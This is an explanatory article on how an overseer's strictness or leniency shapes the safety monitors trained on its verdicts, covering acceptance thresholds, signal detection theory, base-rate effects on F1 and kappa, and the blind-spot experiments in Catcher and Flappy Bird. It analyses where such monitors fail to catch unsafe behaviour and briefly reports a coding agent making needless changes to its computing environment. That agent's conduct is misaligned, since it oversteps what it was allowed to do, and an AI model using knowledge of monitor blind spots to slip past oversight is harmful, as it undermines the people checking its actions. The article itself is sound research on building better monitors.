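# How an overseer's strictness or leniency changes what a learned safety signal captures

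## What does it mean for an overseer to be strict or lenient?

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or program that judges whether an AI system's behavior is acceptable. Examples include a safety driver in a self-driving car and a language model that checks another model's answers. Developers can rarely have an overseer judge every case, so they often collect its verdicts and train a second model, called a monitor, to predict them in new cases. The measure of danger that the monitor learns to output is called a safety signal. A strict overseer lets less pass than a lenient one, and a monitor trained on an overseer's verdicts also learns how strict that overseer is.

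Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossing of hospital corridors on its way to a ward. Going straight is quickest, turning left takes slightly longer, waiting for a crowd to clear adds several minutes, and turning right leads to a flight of stairs. The robot turns left. A strict overseer stops it because a better move was available, while a lenient one allows it because left is nearly as good. Both know exactly how good each move is, and they disagree only about how much worse than the best a move may be.

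### The acceptance rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has a notation for this. Call the robot's situation the state, *s*, and a move an action, *a*. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. The best action in that state is a\*. The overseer's rule is then to flag action *a* in state *s*, that is, to give the verdict "unacceptable", when

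Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a) ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the value gap, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available in the same situation. The overseer accepts any action whose gap is below the threshold δ (delta). Suppose the four moves at the crossing are worth 10, 9, 6 and −20, so their gaps are 0, 1, 4 and 30. A strict overseer with δ = 0.5 flags every move except straight on, while a lenient one with δ = 5 flags only the stairs.

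Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to simulate overseers for the experiment that first compared the two ends of the range. Their strict overseer accepts nothing but the optimal action. Their lenient one accepts most actions and objects only to those of much lower value. (Setting δ to exactly zero would overshoot the strict end: the best action has a gap of zero, so the rule would flag that as well. The strictest usable threshold lies just above zero.)

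δ comes in units of reward, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. A threshold of 5 is lenient at the hospital crossing and would be severe in a game where scores run into the thousands. To set their lenient overseers, Ramakrishnan and colleagues listed all the value gaps in a task, sorted them from the smallest to the largest, and cut the list at a chosen percentile. The higher the percentile, the more lenient the overseer. This fixes what share of the possible mistakes passes. It does not fix how much harm the passing mistakes do, which depends on the task.

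The rule idealises a judge in two ways. First, it assumes that somebody knows Q\*. A researcher can get Q\* in a simulation by training an agent in the true environment, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did, but a nurse watching the robot has only an impression of it. Second, the rule compares an action only with its alternatives. If all four corridors are on fire, the least bad move has a gap of zero, so every overseer accepts it. People who judge a chatbot's replies usually work with severity instead, meaning how harmful an output is on a graded scale, regardless of what else the system might have written. A judge can apply an acceptance threshold to severity in the same way, flagging any output that reaches it.

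### Strictness and skill

Most overseers perceive the value gap imprecisely, so they flag some harmless moves and pass some bad ones. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an overseer who flags a great deal is strict or merely confused. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two. It grew out of work in 1954 by Peterson, Birdsall, Fox and others on detecting signals in noisy communication channels. In *Signal Detection Theory*, a review of the field, Landy calls Green and Swets's 1966 book the classic text.

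Heeger's lecture *Signal Detection Theory* describes two equally well-trained radiologists looking at the same scan. One considers a missed tumour the worst possible outcome and says "tumour" on slight evidence. The other wants to avoid needless surgery and needs stronger evidence to say it. They have the same information but different criteria, where a criterion is the amount of evidence at which a judge switches from "no" to "yes". When an overseer judges an action, flagging a real failure is a hit and passing it is a miss, while flagging an acceptable action is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection.

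In the crossing example, suppose the hospital counts a gap of 4 as a failure but not a gap of 1. Each overseer sees the gap with a normally distributed random error and flags any gap that looks larger than their criterion. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for three of the overseers below and 1 for the fourth.

| Overseer | Flags when the gap looks like | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
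| Strict | 1 or more | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Middling | 2.5 or more | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lenient | 4 or more | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| Sharper-eyed, middling | 2.5 or more | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 93% is about 1.5). The quantity d′, "d-prime", is discriminability: the distance between failures and acceptable actions as the judge perceives them, measured in units of the blur. The criterion, c, is the judge's readiness to flag, and a negative value means a readier judge. A plot of hits against false alarms for every possible criterion gives a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC. The first three overseers sit at different points of one such curve. No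 change of strictness will bring any of them to the fourth overseer's results, which lie on a higher curve.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a hypothetical mammogram reader who calls for further tests when the probability of cancer exceeds 5%. This catches 80 of 100 cancers and sends 20 of 100 healthy women for further tests. Lowering the cut-off to 2% catches 95 cancers but sends 50 healthy women for tests. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first policy and 1.64 for the second, so the reader's skill has hardly changed. The paper calls the 2% cut-off more lenient because it requires less evidence for a "yes". When "yes" means a flag, AI researchers would call the same reader a strict overseer.

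In the table, the meaning of "failure" stays fixed and only the point at which the overseer flags changes, whereas the two overseers at the start had different standards of failure. An overseer who thinks a gap of 4 is tolerable and passes it has applied their own standard correctly, but the verdict is a miss by the hospital's standard. A count of flags cannot distinguish an overseer with a demanding standard from one who holds the hospital's standard but flags on thin evidence, and that distinction determines whether a given label is wrong or only strict.

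Where ought the criterion to be? The theory has an answer, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work. Let the likelihood ratio be how many times more probable the evidence is if the case is a failure than if it is fine. The best policy flags when that ratio exceeds

β\* = [P(fine) / P(failure)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here P stands for probability, V_CR and V_H for the value of a correct rejection and of a hit, and C_FA and C_M for the cost of a false alarm and of a miss. If one action in ten is a failure, the first factor is 9, which favors flagging fewer actions. If the cost of a miss is nine times that of a false alarm, and correct verdicts have zero value, the second factor is 1/9, and the two cancel. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both pressures, because bombs are very rare and missing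 one is a disaster. People shift their criterion in the right direction in response to both, but typically by less than the formula gives.

Language models that act as overseers also have criteria, which can shift without anyone adjusting them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with one planted error. The evidence of the error was always visible, but the researchers varied how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking. The auditors caught nearly every error at every level of detail, but they rejected more correct work as the account grew more detailed. Where the evidence did not show which restaurant each review was about, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7 and the criterion from −0.94 to about −1.6. With hit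 rates at 99% or above, those d′ values depend on a handful of misses and are imprecise, but the rise in false alarms does not depend on them. That rise varied widely between models. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two Anthropic models barely changed.

The auditors needed a different criterion, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that they had become worse at telling good work from bad and would look for a more capable model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measurement to agents that decide whether to use a tool, rather than to overseers. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 for balanced accuracy, the average of their success on cases that call for the tool and cases that do not, yet one hardly ever used the tool and the other used it most of the time. The researchers could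 also shift a model's criterion by further training, with no significant change in its sensitivity (their word for discriminability). When they trained models on the correct answers instead, sensitivity rose and the criterion moved too. Ordinary training on labels, such as training a monitor on verdicts, can therefore change skill and strictness together.

### What the verdicts train

The most direct way to use an overseer's verdicts is to train a model to predict failures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this for agents trained in a simulator that lacked some features of the real world. Given what the agent perceives, the model estimates the probability that the agent's chosen action is unacceptable, and the agent asks for help when the estimate passes a cut-off.

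A predictor of interventions learns from an overseer who watches the agent act and sometimes stops it or takes over. Ramakrishnan and colleagues infer the labels from this behavior, treating an interruption as "unacceptable" and no interruption as "acceptable", so the labels depend on how much the overseer tolerates before intervening.

Cost models and reward models put a number on an action or an output, and developers use that number to train the agent itself: the agent learns to keep the cost low or the reward high. Some learn from pass-or-fail verdicts and inherit a threshold with them. Others learn from comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs, and a comparison needs no line between acceptable and unacceptable. Detection theorists like paired choices for much the same reason. Under the theory's standard assumptions, as Landy shows, the share of pairs a judge gets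 right equals the area under that judge's ROC curve, whatever criterion the judge would use for single cases. (People do still lean towards the first or the second item.)

A content classifier estimates whether a text or image belongs to a forbidden category, and a chatbot's operator might block every reply that scores above some level. That level is separate from the overseer's acceptance threshold. The overseer uses the acceptance threshold before training to label cases that vary by degree, while the operator chooses a cut-off for the model's scores after training.

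The share of correct verdicts is a misleading score for these models when failures are rare. If 5% of actions are failures, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, traces this measure to an 1884 proposal for grading tornado forecasts. Within a year, a critic pointed out that a forecaster with no skill could score very well because tornadoes are rare. Researchers therefore commonly use precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures. Recall, which is the same as the hit rate, is the share of failures that the monitor flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both precision and recall are high. If there are 60 failures and a monitor flags 40 cases, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and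 its F1 is 0.6. F1 also depends on the monitor's cut-off and on how common failures are, so a lower F1 does not by itself mean poorer discrimination.

An overseer's threshold can affect the monitor in three ways, which the hospital robot example illustrates. One is by changing how many moves count as failures. At the crossing, three of the four moves are failures under the strict overseer, but only one is under the lenient overseer.

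An overseer's strictness affects which of a safety monitor's labels are wrong. Suppose the monitor's builders don't ask the overseer to judge the robot's moves, and instead label a move a failure whenever the overseer would have made a different one. If the robot turns left where the overseer would not have, they label the turn a failure. That label is correct if the overseer is strict and considers the turn a failure, but wrong if the overseer is lenient and finds it acceptable.

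An overseer's strictness also affects which situations appear in the data. The strict overseer stops the robot at the crossing and sends it straight on, so the data contain nothing about the left-hand corridor. The lenient overseer lets the robot turn left, so the data include whatever happens there.

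## How does the threshold change how many failures there are to learn from?

Suppose the hospital robot takes 1,000 actions in a week, of which 600 are the best available, 250 have a small value gap, 120 a medium one and 30 a large one. A strict overseer flags everything short of the best, which makes 400 failures. A moderate overseer tolerates the small gaps and flags 150 actions, and a lenient one flags only the 30 with large gaps. The base rate, meaning the share of actions that count as failures, is 40%, 15% or 3% depending on the overseer, even though the robot's actions are the same in each case.

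The strict overseer supplies 400 failures, thirteen times as many as the lenient one, but no additional serious ones. Of the 400, 250 are small gaps and only 30 are large. A monitor trained on them has plenty of examples, but most are of slightly inferior actions.

### The same detector at three base rates

A detector might catch 90% of whatever the overseer counts as a failure and raise a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Under the strict overseer, it catches 0.90 × 400 = 360 failures and wrongly flags 0.05 × 600 = 30 acceptable actions, so its precision is 360/390, or 92%. Under the middling overseer, it catches 135 failures and wrongly flags 42.5 actions on average, so its precision is 135/177.5, or 76%. Under the lenient overseer, it catches 27 failures and wrongly flags 48.5 actions, so its precision falls to 27/75.5, or 36%.

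The detector's error rates never changed. There were fewer failures to catch and more acceptable actions to raise false alarms about. With hit rate H, false-alarm rate FA and base rate p,

precision = Hp / [Hp + FA(1 − p)]

F1 = 2Hp / [p + Hp + FA(1 − p)]

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives equivalent formulas for precision and F1 at any base rate. The table applies them to the robot and adds two monitors that have learned nothing.

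| Overseer | Base rate | Detector's precision | Detector's F1 | Detector's accuracy | F1 of flagging everything | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 92% | 0.91 | 93% | 0.57 | 60% |
| Middling | 15% | 76% | 0.82 | 94% | 0.26 | 85% |
| Lenient | 3% | 36% | 0.51 | 95% | 0.06 | 97% |

As the overseer becomes more lenient, the detector's accuracy rises slightly, but its F1 falls by almost half. To regain 92% precision under the lenient overseer with the same hit rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of acceptable actions to about 0.2%.

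### Why F1 scores under different thresholds do not compare

A monitor that flags every action catches every failure, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the base rate, p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which for the robot is 0.57, 0.26 and 0.06. Flagging everything under the strict overseer therefore has a higher F1 than the good detector has under the lenient one.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a monitor with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging every case. Let *a* be the number of failures and *b* the base rate. If the monitor flags *c* cases at random, it catches *cb* failures on average, so its expected F1 is 2cb/(a + c), which increases with *c*.

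Lipton and colleagues also found that a monitor with calibrated probabilities maximises F1 by flagging every case whose probability of failure is at least half the highest F1 it can reach. Calibrated means that 20% of the cases the monitor scores at 20% really are failures. A monitor that can reach an F1 of 0.9 should flag cases at 45% or above, and one that can reach only 0.5 should flag them at 25% or above. A developer who tunes the cut-off for F1 will therefore get a lower cut-off when failures are rare or hard to recognise, however harmful false alarms are.

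High base rates occur in real safety tests. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on 520 adversarial prompts, 97% of which carried the label "crime". Labelling every prompt "crime" and nothing else scored 0.910 on micro F1, which pools the verdicts from all five harm categories. When the researchers fitted cut-offs on this set, which contains almost no safe text, the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime.

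A change in the base rate can also reverse the ranking of two judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher F1 score, 0.47 to A's 0.45. But A would score higher if violations made up more than about 11% of responses and each judge's error rates stayed the same. A would therefore rank first at the middling overseer's base rate, and B at the lenient overseer's. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) demonstrates such reversals in general and warns that researchers could pick the base rate at which their own method wins.

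A higher F1 score also doesn't show that one set of cases is easier than another. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) built an easy dataset and a hard one, and got the better score on the hard one just by changing the share of anomalies. So F1 scores from different acceptance thresholds can't be compared at face value. This applies to the lower scores that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for some of their lenient conditions, and to any comparison across the three strictness regimes of FlexBench, the content-moderation benchmark in *FlexGuard* (2026).

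One response is to rescale every test to equal numbers of failures and acceptable cases. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this prevalence calibration, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports safety classifiers' F1 on both the original public benchmarks and class-balanced versions. The robot's detector would have an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced test under all three overseers. Its precision on that test would be 95%, but a lenient hospital would see only 36% on its wards. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which does not depend on the base rate.

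Both remedies assume that only the *share* of failures differs between tests, but a new acceptance threshold also changes which actions count as failures. Imagine a monitor that flags 5% of the robot's optimal actions, 40% of those with small gaps, 80% of those with medium gaps and 95% of those with large ones. Under the strict overseer's standard, its hit rate is 56% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Under the lenient standard, the same flags give rates of 95% and 23%, because flags on medium gaps now count as false alarms. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.86 and F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.20, although the monitor has not changed. Reporting how often it flags each size of gap would avoid the problem, but this requires measuring the gaps.

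### Learning from few failures

So far the detector's skill has been fixed. In practice the monitor has to learn from the overseer's labels, and rare failures make that harder. Under the lenient overseer, a monitor that outputs "safe" for all 1,000 actions makes 30 errors, while the detector, which is far more useful, makes 51.5. Training that minimizes the number of errors will therefore favor the useless monitor. Under the strict overseer, the always-"safe" monitor makes 400 errors and the detector makes 70, so the same training will favor the detector.

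Machine-learning researchers call this problem class imbalance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected it to arise with blind spots, their term for situations in which the agent acts unacceptably because it cannot perceive some feature of the real world. They warn that a model trained on only a few blind spots will learn to label every situation as safe.

The usual remedy is to change the mix of the training data. Oversampling repeats the failures until they are as common as the acceptable cases, and undersampling removes some of the acceptable cases. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates synthetic failures by picking a real failure and one of its nearest neighbors among the other failures, then placing a new case at a random point on the line between them.

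Balancing the data gives the monitor a false base rate. Raising the share of failures from 3% to 50% multiplies the odds of failure by 0.97/0.03, or about 32. If an action has a true 20% chance of being a failure, its odds rise from 0.25 to about 8, and an ideal learner would estimate the chance at 89%. The order of the actions, from most to least suspicious, stays the same. A monitor that flags everything above 50% will now flag far more, but lowering the original monitor's cut-off from 50% to 3% would have produced the same flags.

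Experimental results mostly fit this account. In a benchmark in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), SMOTE beat untouched data in 83.5% of comparisons on the G-mean, which combines hits and correct rejections at one cut-off. It won only 49.7% on the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking across all cut-offs. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the cut-off on untouched data gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did. Weaker learners may gain more from SMOTE. In a comparison by Kovács on 104 datasets, cited in the same survey, SMOTE raised the average area under the curve for a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881.

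*TWGuard* (2026) directly tested how the share of unsafe examples affects a safety classifier for chatbots. It compared training on Taiwanese data with a natural 7.2% share of unsafe text against training on a balanced version. The natural mix gave higher precision and a slightly higher F1, but slightly lower recall.

Recalibration is meant to turn the inflated scores back into accurate probabilities. In the idealised case, dividing the odds by 32 is enough. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that this kind of correction repaired the damage from undersampling but not from SMOTE, because SMOTE's synthetic failures change what failures look like as well as how common they seem. Across the study's five datasets, the damage from SMOTE was small, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies growing by 0.009. Undersampling was much worse, raising the gap from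 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 acceptable cases per failure. Fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities cut the error by up to 66%, with almost no loss in ranking.

Medical researchers are more pessimistic about rebalancing. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that it commonly degraded the calibration of clinical risk models, and Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the harm. It seems safest for a developer to try a tuned cut-off on the natural data first and, if they still rebalance, to check the probabilities on untouched data.

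Ramakrishnan and colleagues oversampled the blind spots until they were as numerous as the other situations, then trained a random forest. They used a held-out 30% of the data to choose the cut-off at which the share of flagged situations matched the estimated share of blind spots. If that estimate is right, misses and false alarms are equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. But matching the share does not correct the predicted probabilities, and an agent needs accurate ones to weigh the risk of an error against the burden of asking for help.

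Reweighting the verdicts does not add new failures. If the hospital sets aside 30% of the lenient overseer's verdicts for choosing a cut-off, they will include about 9 failures, leaving about 21 for training. Copying the 21 adds no information, and *Tipping the Balance* cautions that repeated copies can lead a model to memorise them. Having few failures also makes test results less precise. A monitor that catches 27 of 30 failures has a measured hit rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. If it catches 360 of 400, the interval runs from 87% to 93%. The lenient overseer would have to review more than 13,000 actions to collect 400 serious failures.

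### Agreement between raters

Before training a monitor, developers often ask two people to judge the same cases and measure how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater gave as many flags as before but placed them at random.

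Suppose two raters agree on 90% of cases. If each flags half the cases, they would both flag 25% by chance and both pass 25%, so chance agreement (P_e) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If each flags a tenth, the chance figures are 1% and 81%, so P_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a case with nine-tenths "yes" instead of one-tenth and also get 0.44. They trace the paradox of high agreement with low kappa to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In 1988, Thompson and Walter's *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* had discussed how strongly kappa depends on the true prevalence of a condition.

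The effect also appears when the raters' skill stays fixed. Suppose two raters each have the detector's 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and make their errors independently. Under the strict, middling and lenient standards, they agree on 87%, 89% and 90% of the robot's actions, but kappa falls from 0.73 to 0.63 to 0.30. Someone who looked only at kappa might wrongly conclude that the lenient guidelines were confusing.

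When failures are rare, a low kappa still reflects real disagreement about which cases fail. If two raters each flag 10 cases in 100 and agree on 90 of the 100, they have both flagged only 5 of the 15 cases that either flagged. If each flags 50 and they again agree on 90, they have both flagged 45 of 55. The high overall agreement in the first example comes mostly from the 85 cases that both raters passed.

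Raw agreement between judges can be uninformative when flags are very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge flagged needless changes to the computing environment in 0.17% of one coding agent's code-writing runs. If two judges each flagged 0.17% of runs but never the same run, they would agree on 99.7% of runs, yet their kappa would be just below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa because either can mislead on its own.

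Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.80 when the two raters flag half the cases and 0.88 when they flag a tenth, so it rises as flags become rarer, while kappa falls. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to treating the two as interchangeable. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the verbal grades customarily used for kappa values do not apply to AC1.

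Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately. For the raters who flag a tenth of cases, these are 50% and 94%, so the weakness is easy to see. Agreement on flags has the same formula as F1, with one rater's verdicts treated as the truth, so it too tends to fall as failures become rarer. If the correct verdicts are known for a sample of cases, developers can measure each rater's hits and false alarms directly. Collot and colleagues argue that agreement is the wrong measure in that situation.

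## What happened when a strict and a lenient overseer taught the same monitor?

In the experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the lenient overseer produced the better monitor when the overseer watched the agent play and corrected it, but the worse monitor when the overseer judged randomly chosen situations. The worse monitor was the expected result, because a lenient overseer supplies fewer failures to learn from. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues extended the work to overseers who play imperfectly and found that more accurate labels could leave the agent worse off.

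### An agent with a missing feature

Suppose a self-driving car learns in a simulator that contains no ambulances, and its sensors cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. On a real road it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training won't fix this, because the car can only pull over for every large white vehicle or for none. But a monitor that predicts blind spots can learn that the car sometimes makes mistakes around large white vehicles, so that the car can ask for help when it meets one.

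The monitor works with situations, meaning what the agent perceives. Several real states can produce the same situation, as when the ambulance and the white car look the same to the agent. A situation counts as a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of those states. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or color, because otherwise the monitor would have nothing to generalize from.

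The experiments used two video games, each with a training version and an altered version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, fruit falls and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen. In the training version, the agent earns more points the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the altered version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruit on the right is bad. The agent earns more points the further it stays from bad fruit, and loses 100 points for being directly underneath. The agent cannot see which fruit is bad, so it chases all of it.

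In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It earns 10 points for each pipe it passes, loses 10 for a crash and gains 0.1 whenever it flies high. The altered version has steel pipes and copper pipes, which the agent can't tell apart. The agent should fly low near copper pipes, and it loses 100 points if it flies high there.

### Two overseers and five kinds of feedback

The strict overseer accepted only the best action, while the lenient one accepted any action whose value gap was below the 95th percentile of all gaps in Catcher, or the 70th in Flappy Bird. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose these percentiles by hand so that the failures, such as being too close to a bad fruit, matched intuition.

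Each overseer then gave feedback in five ways, which differ in where the situations come from and in what the researchers record:

- **Random, verdicts.** The researchers draw states at random, and the overseer says whether the agent's action is acceptable in each.
- **Random, mismatches.** The states are again random, but the researchers see only what the overseer would do. They record a failure wherever the agent would do something else.
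- **Demonstrations, mismatches.** The overseer plays the game, and the researchers record a failure wherever the agent would have moved differently.
- **Demonstrations, verdicts.** The overseer plays, then reviews each mismatch and says whether the agent's move would have been acceptable.
- **Corrections.** The agent plays while the overseer watches. If the overseer sees an unacceptable action, it stops the agent and supplies a better one.

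### Two ways for a label to mislead

All five kinds of feedback contain what Ramakrishnan and colleagues call state representation noise. The overseer judges real states, but the agent can record each verdict only under the situation it perceived. Suppose the agent is in the same situation ten times, with the paddle under a fruit on the right of the screen. Seven times the fruit is good and the overseer accepts the agent's move, and three times it is bad and the overseer flags the same move. Every verdict is correct, but the agent has seven "acceptable" labels and three "unacceptable" ones for what looks like a single case. The situation should be labeled a "blind spot", because one bad state is enough to make it one. A flag from a direct verdict therefore proves that a situation is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels can prove that it is safe.

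Action mismatch noise affects only feedback that compares the agent's moves with the overseer's. A move can differ from the overseer's and still be acceptable, like the hospital robot's left turn under a lenient overseer, and the comparison then records a false failure. Suppose the agent and the overseer would move differently in 40 of 100 states. The comparison flags all 40, whether the overseer is strict or lenient. Under a strict overseer all 40 are real failures, because any move other than the best is unacceptable by definition. Under a lenient overseer perhaps 5 are, and the other 35 flags are false. Asking the overseer directly whether each move is acceptable would remove those 35.

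### Recovering the truth from conflicting labels

Settling conflicting labels by majority vote fails, according to *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, MIT CSAIL's own account of the work. If the car acted acceptably nine times out of ten in the situation that sometimes contains an ambulance, a majority vote would label that situation safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm instead. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several observers may note down different answers and nobody knows the true one. The algorithm estimates three things in turn:

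1. how likely each situation is to be a blind spot;
2. the prior, meaning the overall share of blind spots;
3. the confusion matrix, a small table of how often blind spots receive flags and how often safe situations do.

It starts by taking the share of flags in each situation as a rough guess at the probability of a blind spot. From these guesses it computes the prior and the confusion matrix, uses those to improve the guesses, and repeats until the numbers settle. For a situation with *f* flags and *g* acceptable labels, the improved guess is

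P(blind spot) = α b^f (1 − b)^g / [α b^f (1 − b)^g + (1 − α) s^f (1 − s)^g]

where α is the prior, *b* is the flag rate in blind spots and *s* is the flag rate in safe situations.

As an example, three situations have ten labels each, with zero, one and six flags. The initial guesses for the chance that each is a blind spot are 0%, 10% and 60%. These give a prior of 23% and flag rates of 53% in blind spots and 14% in safe situations. Putting those figures back into the formula changes the guesses to under 0.1%, about 0.5% and 99%. The algorithm now treats an occasional flag as normal for a safe situation and six flags in ten as a sign of a blind spot.

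That conclusion is sensible if the flags come from mismatches, but wrong if they come from direct verdicts. When a situation is truly safe, the agent's action is acceptable in every state behind it, so an accurate overseer never flags it. The researchers could therefore fix the confusion matrix's row for safe situations in advance, at 100% acceptable labels and 0% flags. This sets *s* to zero, so a single flag makes the probability of a blind spot 100%. In the example, the situation with one flag jumps from 0.5% to 100%, while the one with ten acceptable labels settles at about 3%, because a bad state may not have come up yet. With mismatch feedback, no row can be fixed, so the algorithm has to estimate everything.

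The result in the fixed row depends on an overseer who never flags an acceptable action by mistake. The simulated overseers could not make this mistake, but a person could. If a person wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable actions and each situation collected 100 labels, about 63% of the safe situations would receive at least one false flag, and the algorithm would mark all of those as blind spots.

Later work supports using Dawid-Skene when errors are one-sided. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which three to seven annotators voted on each item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, as also happens with state representation noise.

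However, the algorithm uses one flag rate for all blind spots. According to *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026), it can represent different error rates for rare and common classes but does not model how hard each item is. A single rate suits Catcher, where bad fruit is equally likely anywhere on the right. On real roads, ambulances might make up one in twenty white vehicles outside a hospital but one in ten thousand on a motorway.

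In the blind-spot study, Dawid-Skene outperformed majority vote by a wide margin on random data under both overseers. It also performed well on demonstrations from the strict overseer. On demonstrations from the lenient overseer, it did no better than majority vote because so many safe situations were falsely flagged.

### What leniency did to the monitor

The researchers trained the monitor on the cleaned labels and scored it with F1. They tested it on situations that had appeared in the feedback ("seen") and on situations that had not ("unseen"). The results for Catcher were:

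| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random, mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, verdicts | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With random verdicts, leniency lowered F1 on unseen situations from 0.994 to 0.700. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to having fewer blind spots to learn from. Part of it may occur because F1 usually drops when blind spots are rarer, even if the monitor is just as accurate. A monitor that catches 99.5% of blind spots and wrongly flags 0.5% of other situations has an F1 of 0.995 if half of all situations are blind spots, but 0.80 if one in a hundred is. Neither paper gives the share of blind spots under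 each overseer, so readers can't tell how much of the fall reflects a worse monitor.

The rules of Catcher also suggest that the strict overseer set an easier problem. The agent chases every fruit, and the best response to a bad one is to move away. By the strict standard, almost any situation with the fruit on the right is therefore a blind spot, so the monitor only has to learn which half of the screen the fruit is in. By the lenient standard, it must also learn how close the agent can get to the fruit before the situation counts as a blind spot.

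With corrections, F1 rose instead, from 0.461 under the strict overseer to 0.520 under the lenient one on unseen situations, and from 0.478 to 0.636 on seen ones. This rise is harder to attribute to the metric itself, since rarer failures normally lower F1. The researchers attribute it to where each overseer lets the agent go. The strict overseer redirects the agent whenever it departs from the best move, so the agent follows the overseer's own path, well away from bad fruit. The resulting data resemble demonstrations, and corrections and demonstrations do score nearly the same under the strict overseer. The lenient overseer waits until the danger is serious, so the agent gets closer to bad fruit before being corrected, and the monitor sees more of the situations in which the agent will go wrong.

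Lack of coverage can also mislead the monitor. Good fruit falls on the right as well, and a good player moves towards it. The strict overseer's data therefore contain many situations with the paddle close to a fruit on the right, but the fruit is nearly always good and the label nearly always "acceptable". Since good and bad fruit look the same to the agent, the monitor gets evidence that these situations are safe, when they are the most dangerous in the game. This would explain F1 scores below 0.5 on a problem that the same method solved almost perfectly from random data. A monitor that flagged everything would match the F1 score of 0.461 if 30% of situations were blind spots.

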